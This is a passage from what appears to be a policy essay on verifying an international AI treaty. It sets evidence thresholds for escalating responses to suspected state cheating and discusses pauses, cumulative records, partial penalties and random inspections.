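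The thresholds below are only illustrative. They assume that 2 percent of parties cheat and that the sources are independent.

| Response | Worth taking above | Evidence must multiply the odds by | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5% | 3 | An odd entry in a computing log |
| Inspection | 25% | 16 | One alarm from the test (18) |
| Private protest | 60% | 74 | The alarm and the power records (180) |
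| Public charge | 90% | 441 | Both, plus a witness worth a factor of 3 (540) |
| Sanction | 95% | 931 | Both, plus an inspection finding worth a factor of 10 (1,800) |

An evaluation alone justifies no more than an inspection. A government that was more suspicious to begin with could respond to the same alarm with a private protest, without an inspection first. It would be better for the treaty to tie each response to the factors in the third column, which the agency can estimate, than to each government's opinion of its rival.

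States need a channel for asking early questions about a test result. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an alert system for AI incidents that the two countries are discussing. That system could also carry these questions. Baker and colleagues recommend a standing consultative commission of experts, an idea from arms control, to resolve ambiguities.

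The responses they propose escalate from requests for clarification, through focused investigations and more intrusive checks, to temporary pauses and partial penalties. Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending market access between the parties as intermediate consequences.

A pause doesn't fit neatly into a ranking of standards of proof. If a model might be about to help somebody make a pathogen, pausing it at 27 percent suspicion could be sensible, because the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. The treaty should say so explicitly and state that a pause implies no finding of guilt. Otherwise every pause becomes a public charge on much weaker evidence than a charge requires.

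The size of a violation matters as well as how certain it is. A government could be 99 percent sure that a model is one point over the limit, but a violation that small might deserve only a private protest.

### Cheating just below the next step

A state that knows how much confidence each response requires can try to keep the evidence against it just short of the next threshold. If sanctions begin at 95 percent, it will try to keep the evidence from passing 90.

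Removing the milder responses would make this worse. If a treaty's only response were sanctions at 95 percent, a cheat would face no consequences below that level. With questions and inspections at lower levels, a cheat who wants to avoid all consequences has to keep suspicion below 5 percent, which allows only much smaller violations.

A cheating state will also find it harder to stay low for years if the agency keeps a cumulative record. Suppose a cheating state produces an ambiguous finding in half of all years and an honest state in a tenth of them. Each such finding multiplies the odds of cheating by 5, and each year without one multiplies them by 0.56. Starting from a probability of 2 percent, two findings in a row raise it to 34 percent, three to 72 percent and four to 93 percent. The shared-error problem applies here too. If an honest state's unusual chips produce the same odd reading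 every year, the repeated readings add no evidence to the first, and someone has to inspect the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose that the parties could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a state from committing ambiguous violations that add up to a significant one. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 100 under the full sanction. With a strict threshold above 70 percent, a state under 70 percent suspicion loses nothing, so cheating is worthwhile. A fifth of the sanction would make it lose 20, which is more than the gain. But three in ten of the states under that much suspicion are innocent, and they would lose 20 as well.

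An inspection makes this distinction much better. If it exposes a cheat half the time, and exposure brings the full sanction, a cheat faces an expected penalty of 50. An honest state loses some working time and perhaps a few secrets. The agency should therefore respond to middling evidence with more scrutiny wherever it can, and reserve partial penalties for states that obstruct it.

Inspecting some parties at random would make staying below any step less useful, because a party under little suspicion could still be inspected. On the same figures, the agency would have to inspect more than a fifth of the parties each year for random visits alone to remove the incentive to cheat. That would be manageable if the treaty covered only the few countries that can train the largest models, but it would mean a lot of visits if every data centre counted.
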